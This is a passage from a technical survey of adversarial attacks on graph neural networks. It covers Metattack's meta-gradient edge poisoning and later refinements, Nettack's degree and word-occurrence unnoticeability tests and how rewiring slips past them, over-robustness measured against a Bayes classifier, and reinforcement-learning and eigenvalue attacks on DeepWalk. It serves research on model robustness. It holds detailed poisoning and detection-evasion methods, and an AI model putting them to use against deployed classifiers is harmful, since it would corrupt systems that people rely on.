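A model with a single weight $\theta$ predicts $\theta$ times a feature. There is one training example and one test example, and the right answer for both is 1. The test feature is 1. The training feature is $1-a$, where $a$ is the weight of an edge that the attacker can add, so a full edge wipes the feature out. Training starts at $\theta_0=0$ and takes one step of size 0.5 on half the squared error, which gives

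$$\theta_1=0-0.5\,\big(0\cdot(1-a)-1\big)(1-a)=0.5\,(1-a).$$

Without the edge, the weight is 0.5, the test prediction is 0.5 and the test loss is $\tfrac12(0.5-1)^2=0.125$. If the attacker fixes the weight at 0.5 and computes the gradient of the test loss with respect to the edge, the result is zero because the edge does not change the test feature. An attack with fixed weights would therefore not select this edge.

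With retraining, the test loss is

$$\tfrac12\big(0.5(1-a)-1\big)^2=\frac{(1+a)^2}{8},$$

and its slope at $a=0$ is 0.25. The chain rule gives the same figure. The test loss changes by −0.5 per unit of weight, the learned weight changes by −0.5 per unit of edge, and the product is 0.25. If the attacker adds the whole edge, the training feature becomes zero, the weight never leaves zero and the test loss rises to 0.5.

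The slope only estimates the effect of a whole edge. Here it predicts a loss of 0.375, which is too low. The estimate also depends on how long the surrogate trains. After a second training step, the clean weight is 0.75 and the clean test loss is about 0.03. The meta-gradient has shrunk to 0.0625, but a whole edge still raises the loss to 0.5, which is now a larger increase than before.

### One flip per round

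Metattack relaxes the entries of $A$ to real numbers to compute the meta-gradient, but it changes only whole edges. Moving every entry a little in the direction of the gradient would produce a dense matrix of fractional links, which would no longer be a citation graph. Metattack instead gives each pair of nodes a score,

$$S(u,v)=\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}}{dA_{uv}}\,(1-2A_{uv}).$$

If $u$ and $v$ have no edge, the factor in brackets is 1 and the score is the meta-gradient itself. If they have an edge, the factor is −1, because the attacker can only remove it. For example, an existing edge with a meta-gradient of −0.3 scores +0.3, so deleting it ranks above adding a missing edge that scores +0.2.

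Like Nettack, Metattack searches greedily. In each round, it trains the surrogate from fresh random weights on the graph as altered so far, differentiates back through the training run and flips the permitted edge with the highest score. It may not remove a node's last edge, and its changes must pass the same degree test as Nettack's.

Changing 5% of the edges in Cora-ML takes 399 rounds, each with a training run of 100 steps. This is still far less computation than testing candidates one at a time, because a single backward pass scores all 3.9 million pairs of papers, while an exact check would need a separate training run for each pair. Nettack's scores are exact for its surrogate, but Metattack uses a linear estimate, with errors like those in the one-weight case, because no short formula gives the loss after retraining.

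### Cheaper gradients and their memory

Differentiating through training requires storing the weights at every step. Zügner and Günnemann put the memory at $O(N^2+T|\theta|)$ for $N$ nodes, $|\theta|$ weights and $T$ training steps. They also tested several approximations that treat the weights as constants and so need only $O(N^2)$.

The first-order version trains the surrogate for $T$ steps and then takes the gradient at the final weights. In the one-weight case, that is the gradient of zero. The other approximations, which have names beginning with "A-Meta", add up gradients along the way:

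$$\sum_{t}\left(\lambda\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta_t,A)}{\partial A}+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{self}}(\theta_t,A)}{\partial A}\right).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{self}}$ is the loss on the guessed labels. The sum favours edges that raised the loss on average over training. The sum is not strictly derived from the meta-gradient, and Zügner and Günnemann present it as a heuristic.

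| Version | Loss the attacker raises | Gradient | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Train | Labelled nodes | Through all training steps | $O(N^2+T\lvert\theta\rvert)$ |
| Meta-Self | Unlabelled nodes, guessed labels | Through all training steps | $O(N^2+T\lvert\theta\rvert)$ |
| First-order | The attack loss after training | At the final weights only | $O(N^2)$ |
| A-Meta-Train ($\lambda=1$) | Labelled nodes | Summed over steps, weights constant | $O(N^2)$ |
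| A-Meta-Self ($\lambda=0$) | Unlabelled nodes, guessed labels | Summed over steps, weights constant | $O(N^2)$ |
| A-Meta-Both ($\lambda=0.5$) | Both | Summed over steps, weights constant | $O(N^2)$ |

These orders of growth are a poor guide to actual memory use. On Cora-ML, $N^2$ is 7.9 million, and a hundred copies of the surrogate's weights add about 2 million numbers, all of which would fit easily on a phone. But Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, measured 22.0 GB of GPU memory for Meta-Self and Meta-Train on the slightly smaller Cora graph, and 13.4 GB for the A-Meta versions. Yoon, In and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, measured only 5.5 GB for Meta-Self on a Cora graph of the same size. Most of the memory probably goes to intermediate results that the software stores for the backward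 pass, and how much it stores varies with the implementation.

The approximations don't save time either. Liu and colleagues measured 692 seconds for the approximations on Cora and 172 seconds for the full meta-gradient. Zügner and Günnemann had expected similar running times, since the approximations also compute a gradient for every pair of nodes at every training step.

The $N^2$ term limits the size of graph that Metattack can handle. Zügner and Günnemann estimated that an ordinary GPU could handle about 20,000 nodes. On PubMed, which is about that size, A-Meta-Self with 30 training steps raised the GCN's error from 13.8% to 16.4%. For larger graphs, Yoon and colleagues cut the graph into pieces of at most 3,000 nodes, attacked each piece separately and applied all the flips to the full graph. On a Reddit graph of 231,443 nodes, changing 0.05% of the edges this way lowered accuracy from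 95.17% to 95.04%. Because the budget was tiny, this result is weak evidence of how well the attack would work at that scale with more changes.

### Results with 5% of the edges changed

Zügner and Günnemann ran each attack on five random splits of the nodes into labelled and unlabelled sets, and trained each target model ten times per attack. The table shows the percentage of unlabelled nodes that the GCN misclassified after each attack changed 5% of the edges.

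| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| DICE (random, knows all labels) | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| First-order | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| Nettack on random targets | – | 31.9 | – |
| A-Meta-Train | 21.8 | 31.9 | 11.9 |
| A-Meta-Both | 20.7 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| Meta-Train | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Meta-Self | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |
| Meta-gradient with the true test labels | 21.0 | 34.2 | 25.6 |

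Meta-Self does the most damage of the attacks an outsider could carry out, raising the error on Cora-ML by almost half and more than tripling it on PolBlogs. The attacker loses little by guessing the labels. With the true labels, the attack is stronger on PolBlogs, about equal on Citeseer and weaker on Cora-ML.

Nettack appears in the table because Zügner and Günnemann adapted it to a global goal, attacking a randomly chosen node with each flip. It came fairly close to Meta-Self on Citeseer but did not finish within three days on the other two graphs.

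The first-order attack hardly works, even though it uses the same surrogate and the same number of flips. This is the best evidence in the table that an edge's effect on training matters. Similarly, Yoon and colleagues found that Metattack lost much of its force on Citeseer when they trained the surrogate beforehand and froze its weights. However, Liu and colleagues later built an attack that also leaves out the second derivatives and still cut a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 83.6% to 78.1%. It assigns each possible edge a probability, adjusts all the probabilities together and draws the actual flips at the end. The whole attack took 15 seconds and 1.6 GB of memory. A greedy search seems to need the full meta-gradient more than a search over all edges at once does.

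The damage depends heavily on the budget. With 1% of the edges changed, Meta-Self raised the GCN's error only from 16.6% to 17.0% on Cora-ML and from 28.5% to 29.2% on Citeseer. With 10% changed, the error reached 34.5% on Cora-ML and 38.6% on Citeseer. At that budget, Meta-Train did slightly more damage than Meta-Self on Cora-ML and PolBlogs. Cutting the surrogate's training from 100 steps to 10 made Meta-Self stronger against the GCN on Cora-ML, with an error of 29.7%, but weaker on the other two graphs.

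On Citeseer, the attack removed the benefit of having a graph. Zügner and Günnemann compared the GCN and the Column Network with a logistic regression that used only the words in each paper. Both networks did better than the regression on the clean graph, but worse after the attack changed 5% of the edges. Their accuracies were about 71.5% before the attack and 65.4% and 67.8% after it. The regression's accuracy must therefore have been above 67.8%, which means the links had added less than four percentage points on the clean graph.

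The damage carried over unevenly to other models. On PolBlogs, DeepWalk's error went from 5.3% to 59.0%, worse than random guessing between its two classes. On Citeseer, Metattack didn't raise DeepWalk's error, while DICE's random changes raised it from 34.8% to 39.1%. The Column Network's error on Cora-ML rose by three percentage points, compared with eight for the GCN.

In all of these attacks, the attacker had the complete graph. In a separate test, Zügner and Günnemann gave the attacker a subgraph with 30% of Cora-ML's nodes, consisting of the labelled papers and some of their neighbours. With a 10% budget, the attack raised the GCN's error to 21.2%, compared with 34.5% when the attacker had the complete graph.

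### Swapping the weights

The first-order results suggest that Metattack works mainly by making the model learn worse weights. Zügner and Günnemann tested this directly on Cora-ML with a much larger budget of 25% of the edges. They trained one model on the clean graph and another on the poisoned graph, then evaluated each set of weights on the other graph.

Weights trained on the clean graph gave 85% accuracy on that graph and 83% on the poisoned one, so changing a quarter of the edges had little effect when the weights stayed the same. Weights trained on the poisoned graph gave only 52% on the clean graph, so restoring every original edge after training was not enough to repair the model.

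This heavily altered graph would be nearly harmless as an evasion attack. A model trained before the tampering would lose about two percentage points of accuracy, but one retrained on the altered graph would lose more than thirty. Nettack's direct attacks, by contrast, succeed with or without retraining.

So few edge flips can spoil the model's weights partly because labels are scarce. Only 281 papers in Cora-ML are labelled, so a 5% budget gives the attacker more than one flip per labelled paper. Yoon and colleagues found that nearly all of Metattack's flips touch a labelled node.

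### The edges that Metattack changes

Zügner and Günnemann sorted Meta-Self's changes on Cora-ML by type, as a share of all flips.

| | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Edges added | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| Edges removed | 15.3% | 3.9% |

About four in five changes are added edges, most of which link papers on different topics. Most of the removed edges linked papers on the same topic. One would expect this pattern from an attack on a model that relies on homophily.

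A much simpler attack, DICE ("delete internally, connect externally"), can produce the same pattern. It chooses at random whether to add or remove an edge, adding edges only between classes and removing them only within a class. DICE has the true labels of all the nodes, which Metattack lacks, yet it raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML only to 18.0%. Meta-Self reached 24.5% despite using about 13% of its budget on edges that appear to help the classifier. Linking different classes is therefore only part of the explanation, and much depends on which nodes the attacker links.

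Zügner and Günnemann looked for a further pattern in the added edges and found little. They compared these edges with the original graph by the distance between the two nodes before the attack, the nodes' degrees and the number of shortest paths along each edge, and the distributions overlapped heavily. Metattack tended slightly to connect nodes that were far apart and had few links. The tendency towards low degrees fits the GCN's weighting, in which a link to a node with few links counts for more. Neither tendency was strong enough to identify the fake edges, and the paper leaves open what makes them so harmful.

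### Criticisms and refinements since 2019

Most later work keeps Metattack's loop of training, scoring and flipping, but changes the loss. Cross-entropy is known to waste the attack's budget, and Peng and Xu (2026), in *Surrogate as Teacher*, explain this through the size of the gradient that each node contributes. If the model gives a node's supposed class the probability $q$, cross-entropy contributes $2(1-q)$, which is largest for nodes that the model already gets confidently wrong. A node with $q=0.01$ contributes 1.98, while an undecided node with $q=0.5$ contributes 1. Metattack can therefore keep adding edges around nodes that the model already misclassifies.

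GraD replaces the logarithm of the probability $q$ that the model assigns to a node's correct class with $q$ itself. The node's contribution to the gradient becomes $2q(1-q)$, which is 0.5 for an undecided node and only about 0.02 for one that is already confidently misclassified. The attack therefore favors edge flips that can still change a prediction.

Peng and Xu also object to the guessed labels in Meta-Self. Each guess is a single class, so a paper that the surrogate finds 51% likely to be about theory counts the same as one it finds 99% likely. The guesses also come from the clean graph and never change, however far the attack has gone. Their own attack, MetaDist, compares two surrogates instead. A "teacher", trained first on the clean graph, supplies a full set of class probabilities $P$ for every unlabelled node. A "student", trained on the altered graph in each round, produces its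 own probabilities $Q$. The attack raises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_c Q_c\ln\frac{Q_c}{P_c},$$

averaged over the unlabelled nodes. Its gradient is small where the student agrees with the teacher and also where it confidently disagrees, so the pressure falls on undecided nodes. After each round the teacher takes one small step using the student's latest training gradient. Retraining it fully on the altered graph would make it identical to the student, and there would be no difference left to increase.

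MetaDist reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora to 67.2% by changing 5% of the edges. Most of this effect comes from the choice of divergence. Accuracy was 75.0% with the ordinary Kullback–Leibler divergence, about the same as under Meta-Self, but only 68.4% with a fixed teacher. MetaDist also caused more confident errors than GraD, whose errors clustered near the decision boundary.

Yoon and colleagues designed an attack, Metacon, that changes the surrogate's training loss. Metattack computes this loss only on labelled nodes, which they believe is why it neglects edges between unlabelled nodes. Metacon adds a term for the unlabelled nodes. It copies the graph, removes some edges from the copy, and trains the surrogate to give each node similar outputs in both graphs. In their tests, Metacon lowered the GCN's accuracy to 75.3% on Cora and 63.9% on Citeseer, compared with 76.9% and 65.9% for Meta-Self.

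The rankings change from study to study, so it is hard to say how much progress these refinements represent. The table gives a GCN's accuracy (%) on Cora with 5% of the edges changed.

| Study | No attack | Meta-Self | GraD | The study's own attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 83.6 | 75.5 | 82.3 | 78.1 |
| Yoon and colleagues | 83.6 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 75.3 |
| Peng and Xu | 82.8 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 67.2 |

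Meta-Self gives nearly the same result in all three studies. GraD is almost harmless in one, equal to Meta-Self in another and clearly stronger in the third. Liu and colleagues note that GraD was originally tested on the whole graph rather than only its largest connected part, which may explain some of the difference. Metacon's lead also disappears in Peng and Xu's tests on Cora, where its better version leaves accuracy at 76.8%. MetaDist has the largest reported lead and beat every rival on all four graphs in Peng and Xu's tests, but so far the evidence comes only from Peng and Xu, who developed it.

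*Information Entropy-Driven Black-box Transferable Adversarial Attack Method for Graph Neural Networks* makes another criticism, that Meta-Self and, to a lesser degree, GraD fit their surrogate too closely. The usual test is whether an attack also works on a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. In Peng and Xu's experiments on Citeseer, Meta-Self lowered a GCN's accuracy by almost four percentage points but a GAT's by only 0.2. MetaDist, another meta-gradient attack, lowered the GAT's accuracy by 6.7 points, so the weakness isn't inherent in meta-gradients.

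The surrogate may also train differently from the victim. In graph prompt learning, the operator freezes the weights of a pretrained GNN and tunes only a small set of added inputs called prompt tokens. Jia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt as a Double-Edged Sword*, argue that ordinary meta-gradient attacks model this case incorrectly because they simulate the training of a whole GNN. The swapped-weights result on Cora-ML is consistent with this, since edges chosen to spoil training do little to a model whose weights stay fixed. Jia and colleagues' attack, MetaGpro, uses a frozen GNN with tunable prompts as its surrogate, which outperformed a conventional surrogate in 96% of their evaluations.

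## What counts as a small change to a graph

An adversarial example should change a classifier's prediction without changing the correct label. Nobody can tell by looking at a large graph whether the correct label has changed, so anyone who sets a limit on the attacker has to argue that changes within that limit preserve it.

A budget alone is weak evidence that a change is small. Zügner and colleagues worried that a difficult target might need a large budget, which would make the altered graph look unrealistic. They therefore gave Nettack two tests, one on node degrees and one on which words occur together.

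### The degree test

In many real networks, most nodes have few links and a few nodes have very many. The share of nodes with degree $x$ falls roughly as a power law, $p(x)\propto x^{-\alpha}$. Nettack estimates the exponent from the $n$ nodes that have at least $d_{\min}$ links:

$$\alpha\approx 1+n\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\tfrac12}\right]^{-1}.$$

It does this for the original graph, for the altered graph, and for the two lists of degrees pooled together. For each fit it then computes a log-likelihood $l$, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted law gives to the observed degrees. The test statistic is

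$$\Lambda=2\left(l_{\text{original}}+l_{\text{altered}}-l_{\text{pooled}}\right).$$

$\Lambda$ is close to zero if one shared law describes both graphs about as well as two separate laws. Nettack allows an edge flip only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004.

This threshold comes from an unusually high p-value. When two large samples come from the same power law, $\Lambda$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. By convention, a statistician would call the samples different only if $\Lambda$ exceeded 3.84, which happens by chance one time in twenty. This guards against false alarms, but Zügner and colleagues reasoned that someone looking for tampering would worry more about missing it. They could not easily compute the probability of a miss, but it falls as the rate of false alarms rises, so they set the p-value at 0.95. At that level, the test would flag 95% of pairs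 of samples from the same power law.

The test is less strict than the 95% figure suggests, because that figure applies to two independent samples. An altered graph is a copy of the original in which nearly every node keeps its degree, so the two lists of degrees are bound to be very similar. $\Lambda$ depends only on how many nodes in each graph reach $d_{\min}$ and on the sum of the logarithms of their degrees. Nettack can therefore update the test in constant time after each flip, but an added link in one place can also offset a removed link in another.

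### The word test

Nettack lets the attacker delete any word from a paper, since a deletion can't create a new combination of words. For additions, it builds a second graph in which the nodes are words and an edge joins two words that occur together in at least one paper. A random walker starts at one of the words in paper $u$, picked at random, and takes one step. The probability that it lands on word $i$ is

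$$p(i\mid S_u)=\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j},$$

where $S_u$ is the set of words in the paper, $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ occur together somewhere, and $d_j$ is the number of words that $j$ occurs with. The attacker may add word $i$ only if this probability exceeds half of the highest possible value, which a word would reach by occurring with every word in the paper.

Suppose a paper contains only "bayesian", which occurs with 10 other words, and "results", which occurs with 1,000. A word linked to both has a probability of ½(1/10 + 1/1000) = 0.0505, so the threshold is about 0.025. A word linked only to "bayesian" scores 0.05 and passes, while one linked only to "results" scores 0.0005 and fails. Because "results" occurs with almost every word, it is weak evidence of what else belongs in the paper.

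### Effect of the tests on the attacks

The tests hardly weakened Nettack. The average of about three changes per target on Cora-ML was measured with both tests applied. Without the degree test, $\Lambda$ kept growing as the attack continued, so the degree test did keep the degrees closer to the original.

The word test had a more visible effect. For papers on neural networks, the words that Nettack changed most often included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference" with the test on, and "efforts", "david" and "averages" with it off. The first three had each already appeared at least 25 times in that class, while "david" had never appeared. The test still allowed some odd choices, such as "reported", which was among the most frequently changed words in papers on probabilistic models even though it had appeared there only once.

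Zügner and Günnemann ran Meta-Self on Citeseer with and without the degree test, and the GCN's accuracy fell about as far either way. They concluded that attackers should always satisfy the test, since it makes the changes harder to notice and barely weakens the attack. But because the test restricts the attack so little, passing it is poor evidence that the changes are small. Nearly nine in ten of Metattack's flips on Cora-ML either link papers on different topics or unlink papers on the same topic, and the degree test doesn't measure topics.

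### Keeping the degrees and rewiring the rest

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to change a graph drastically and still pass the degree test. An attacker takes one citation between two theory papers and another between two papers on neural networks, and swaps their endpoints so that each theory paper is linked to a neural network paper. All four papers keep the same number of links, so $\Lambda$ is exactly zero. Repeating the swap can turn a homophilic graph into a heterophilic one.

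Degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree, has the same weakness. Assortativity doesn't change if the attacker swaps only edges whose endpoints have matching degrees. An earlier study had proposed it as a measure of how noticeable an attack is, but Gosch and colleagues point out that effective attacks on Cora and PubMed changed it by less than 1%.

The degree test is even less informative about a single node. Under Nettack's budget of degree plus two, a node with one real neighbour may receive three false ones. Raising its degree from 1 to 4 is unremarkable in a graph of thousands of nodes, but three quarters of its neighbours are now false. It is at least debatable whether the node should still count as a member of its old class.

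### Graphs with a known best answer

Gosch and colleagues studied this question on artificial graphs, where they knew exactly how the data arose. Their generator, the contextual stochastic block model, adds nodes one at a time. It assigns each node to one of two classes with equal probability and draws its features from a normal distribution centred on that class's mean. It then links the node to each earlier node with probability $p$ if they share a class and $q$ if they don't. With 1,000 nodes, $p=0.63\%$ and $q=0.15\%$, the average node has about 3.2 links to its own class and 0.7 to the other, as in Cora.

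The setting $K$ controls how informative the features are. It is the distance between the two class means in standard deviations. The best possible classifier that ignores links gets 68% of nodes right at $K=1$, 83% at $K=2$, 93% at $K=3$ and 99% at $K=5$.

Knowing the generator also makes it possible to compute the Bayes classifier, which picks the more probable class given the features, the links and the labels of the other nodes. No classifier can do better on average. Here it simply adds up evidence. Each new link to the other class lowers the log-odds of the node's own class by

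$$\ln\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}\approx1.44,$$

and deleting a link to its own class lowers them by the same amount. It makes no difference which nodes the attacker picks within a class. The node's own features contribute $K^2/2$ on average, which is worth about a third of a link at $K=1$ and about three links at $K=3$.

For example, suppose a node has three links to its own class and one to the other. Two false links to the other class even the count, and at $K=1$ a third will usually make that class more probable.

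Gosch and colleagues use the Bayes classifier $g$ as the standard for judging another classifier $f$. Suppose both agree on a node $v$ in the original graph $G$, and the attacker produces $\tilde G$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\text{adversarial example:}\quad & g(\tilde G)_v=g(G)_v,\quad f(\tilde G)_v\neq g(G)_v,\\ \text{over-robust example:}\quad & g(\tilde G)_v\neq g(G)_v,\quad f(\tilde G)_v=g(G)_v.\end{aligned}$$

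A model is over-robust when it keeps its prediction after the true class, as given by $g$, has changed. The usual measure of robustness counts this as a success.

The table shows how often common budgets allow a node's true class to change. Gosch and colleagues used each full budget to add links to nodes in the other class, then recorded the percentage of test nodes for which the Bayes classifier's prediction changed.

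| Links added | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 66.6 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| Target's degree | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Target's degree plus two | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

Nettack's budget is the target's degree plus two, which is enough to change the class of nearly every target when features are weak. The two extra links matter a great deal. If all of a node's neighbours share its class, a budget equal to its degree only produces a tie, which the features then break, but two more links are usually enough to change the node's class.

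This casts some doubt on Nettack's result that a GCN classifies only 1% of the target nodes in Cora-ML correctly after an attack with this budget. Some of the predictions counted as wrong may be reasonable given the altered graph. Their number is hard to estimate because Cora-ML has seven classes and no known generative model.

Calling this a change in the true class is open to objection, because the generator picks a node's class before it draws any links, so the attacker's later edits change only the evidence for that class. A paper on neural networks doesn't become a theory paper because someone forged its citations, and a fraudster who befriends honest users is still a fraudster. In such cases the operator would want the classifier to keep its old answer, even if the altered graph no longer supports it. Gosch and colleagues have a different case in mind, in which an attacker takes over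 an honest account and uses it for malicious activity. A model that still classifies the account as honest is then wrong. Whether over-robustness is a fault therefore depends on whether the new links are forged or reflect the node's real behaviour.

### How much robustness was over-robustness

To measure the effect, Gosch and colleagues counted how many changes a model withstood at each node, divided by the node's degree, and averaged the results. They then repeated the count, stopping when the node's true class changed. If the first average is 80% of a node's degree and the second is 60%, a quarter of the model's measured robustness is over-robustness.

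The experiments used several attacks, including a deliberately weak one that links the target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most like its own. These links change the target's true class as fast as links to any other nodes of that class, but they are less likely to fool a GNN. The table gives over-robustness as a percentage of measured robustness, with a budget equal to the target's degree.

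| Model | Weak attack, K = 0.5 | Weak attack, K = 2 | Nettack, K = 0.5 | Nettack, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 30.3 | 14.1 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| GCN with label propagation | 20.9 | 10.3 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Label propagation alone | 13.7 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Network without links | 35.6 | 19.3 | 26.4 | 19.2 |

The network in the last row ignores links, so it is perfectly robust to structure attacks, but at $K=2$ about a fifth of that robustness is undesirable by this standard. A defence that resisted every change within the budget would have the same problem.

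Under Nettack, however, the GCN usually fails before the true class changes, especially at $K=2$. The same budget therefore allows both real adversarial examples and graphs in which the true class has changed. This supports Nettack's basic finding that GCNs are fragile, but not every misclassification under a large budget is proof of it. Gosch and colleagues also found that the models ranked in the same order under strong attacks whether or not the robustness measure accounted for the true class, though the order could change considerably under weak attacks.

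Label propagation reduced over-robustness in every GNN tested. It repeatedly mixes each node's class scores with those of its neighbours, starting from the true labels where available and from the GNN's predictions elsewhere. An ordinary GNN uses labels only during training, whereas the Bayes classifier also uses the neighbours' labels when predicting. At $K=0.5$, adding label propagation raised the GCN's accuracy from 71.5% to 86.1%. At $K=3$ and above, where the features provide most of the information about a node's class, it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Every node in the training graphs had a label, which favours a method that spreads labels.

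In principle, a model can avoid both adversarial and over-robust errors without losing accuracy. Gosch and colleagues proved that, for a single newly added node, minimising these errors together with ordinary ones yields the Bayes classifier, provided that the family of models includes it.

The evidence from real graphs is less direct, because nobody knows the Bayes classifier for Cora-ML. Gosch and colleagues linked test papers in that graph to similar papers from a single wrong topic until the GCN changed its prediction. The median paper with one citation withstood more than ten such links. A paper with one real citation and ten false ones, all to another topic, arguably no longer clearly belongs to its original topic, and they conjecture that the GCN's predictions for the most resistant papers are over-robust.

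They also checked whether Nettack's degree test helps exclude graphs in which the true class has changed. The block model doesn't produce a power-law degree distribution, so they switched to a generator that does and ran Nettack with and without the test. Over-robustness was almost the same in both cases, so the test did little to exclude such graphs.

### Limits per node and relative to degree

A global budget can be very loose for individual nodes. In Cora, which has 5,278 edges, a five per cent budget allows 263 changes, and the attacker can concentrate them on a few nodes and replace their neighbourhoods completely. A local budget, which caps the changes at each node, prevents this.

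Even a very low cap on changes per node doesn't guarantee that a node's true class stays the same. At $K=1$, one false link changes the true class of 9% of nodes, and two false links change it for 26%. A fixed cap also leaves nodes with few links far more exposed than well-connected ones. It may also do little to limit Metattack, because a 5% budget on Cora-ML comes to fewer than two flips per labelled paper. Under a cap of two changes per paper, every flip could still touch a labelled one.

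Setting the budget relative to degree treats nodes more evenly, but a budget of degree plus two is proportionally largest for low-degree nodes, which can least withstand it. A cap of half the degree would stop false neighbours from outnumbering real ones. In the block model, this cap would usually protect a node with four neighbours of its own class, since two false links leave a balance of two in its favour. A node with three neighbours of its own class and one of the other would end up with a tie. A rule based on degree ignores this balance between the classes, which is what matters. Limits on the target's own links also do nothing against influencer attacks.

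### Homophily checks for injected nodes

Node injection, in which the attacker adds new nodes instead of rewiring old ones, needs a different kind of limit. The attacker can choose the new nodes' features freely, and the most damaging choices may look nothing like the nodes around them. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) proposes a limit based on how closely each node resembles its neighbours:

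$$h_u=\cos\left(X_u,\ \sum_{j\in\mathcal N(u)}\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\right).$$

Here $X_u$ is the node's feature vector and $\mathcal N(u)$ is the set of its neighbours. The cosine is highest when the node's features point in the same direction as the weighted sum of its neighbours' features. An attack has "homophily unnoticeability" if it shifts the distribution of these scores over the whole graph by no more than a set amount. The paper also describes an attack whose objective rewards both damage to the classifier and similarity between linked nodes, so it meets the limit only approximately. The attack remains effective.

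The check rules out injected nodes with out-of-place features. According to Gosch and colleagues, an unrestricted injection attack produces a tail in the distribution of scores that the original graph doesn't have. Rewiring existing nodes produces no such tail, so the check is of little use against Nettack or Metattack. An attacker can also look for nodes of the wrong class whose features resemble the target's. Gosch and colleagues argue informally that, in a large enough block-model graph, links to such nodes can change the true class of a low-degree node while barely affecting its score. The score can't be computed on PolBlogs, because its nodes have no features.

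Injected nodes can also pass a homophily check if they are real nodes taken from other graphs. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) tests an attack on models that classify whole graphs of users sharing a news story. The attacker connects a graph to real users from other graphs without changing their features. At budgets of 5% and 25%, no altered graph had a homophily score below those already present in the training graphs, and for most of the models a larger budget raised the scores.

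## Later ways of searching for harmful edges

Nettack and Metattack both search greedily, one flip at a time, on a surrogate model. This approach is difficult if the attacker can't build a good surrogate, or if the graph has too many pairs of nodes to score. Researchers began publishing other kinds of search in the same year as Nettack.

### Learning from the classifier's answers

Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, considered an attacker who can query the classifier but sees only the labels it returns. Their attack, RL-S2V, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to a reward. Each action adds or removes an edge. The program receives a reward only after a fixed number of actions, and the reward is 1 if the classifier mislabels the target and −1 if it doesn't.

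RL-S2V learns a function $Q$ that estimates the final reward for each possible action, assuming that the program acts as well as possible afterwards. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, which is too many to score at every step. RL-S2V therefore splits each action in two, choosing one end $u$ of the edge and then the other end $v$:

$$Q_1(s,u)=\max_v Q_2(s,u,v),$$

where $s$ is the graph as altered so far, together with the target. Each action now takes about 5,400 scores. Both functions are themselves GNNs that score nodes by their surroundings, so a single trained attacker can handle many targets, including some it has never seen.

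In the main test on citation graphs, the attacker could delete just one edge within two links of the target. RL-S2V lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.0% to 71.2%, while deleting a random edge lowered it only to 78.5%. Trying every permitted deletion lowered it to 70.7%, so RL-S2V came close to the best possible result. But exhaustive search takes little computation when only one edge can be deleted, and the test provides little evidence of how well RL-S2V would search for larger sets of changes.

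The trained attacker was less effective when it couldn't query the classifier about its new targets. On 500 other Cora papers, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 75.0%, a little over half the drop that exhaustive search caused.

Dai and colleagues also attacked a classifier that counts the connected components of small artificial graphs. They could compute the correct answer after every change, so they knew whether an attack had altered the true class. In one setting, with graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, RL-S2V lowered accuracy from 98.2% to 41.9%. A gradient attack with full access to the model lowered it only to 64.6%. Dai and colleagues suggest that the classifier's last step, which pools all the node representations, makes the gradients for most edges similar.

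The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) reports that a later method, ReWatt, outperformed RL-S2V, and that ReWatt's developers attribute this partly to a better balance between adding and removing edges.

### Estimating changes in eigenvalues

Nettack damaged DeepWalk with edges chosen to fool a GCN. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018) attacked DeepWalk directly in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*. DeepWalk learns its vectors from random walks through the graph, without labels, and an attacker can't differentiate through the random sampling of those walks.

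Bojchevski and Günnemann got around this with an earlier result that, under certain assumptions, DeepWalk is equivalent to factorising a matrix computed from the graph. If each node gets a vector of $K$ numbers, the best embedding keeps the $K$ largest singular values of this matrix and discards the rest. The loss after ideal training is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}=\Big(\sum_{p>K}\sigma_p^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

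where $\sigma_p$ is the $p$-th largest singular value. The attacker no longer has to simulate training, because the formula already assumes the best possible embedding. What remains is to find flips that increase the discarded part.

Recomputing the singular values for every flip would still be slow, so the attack estimates how they change. It starts from the eigenvectors $u$ and eigenvalues $\lambda$ that solve $Au=\lambda Du$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees. Flipping the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ changes an eigenvalue by approximately

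$$\Delta\lambda\approx\Delta w\left(2u_iu_j-\lambda(u_i^2+u_j^2)\right),$$

with $\Delta w=1$ for an added edge and −1 for a removed one.

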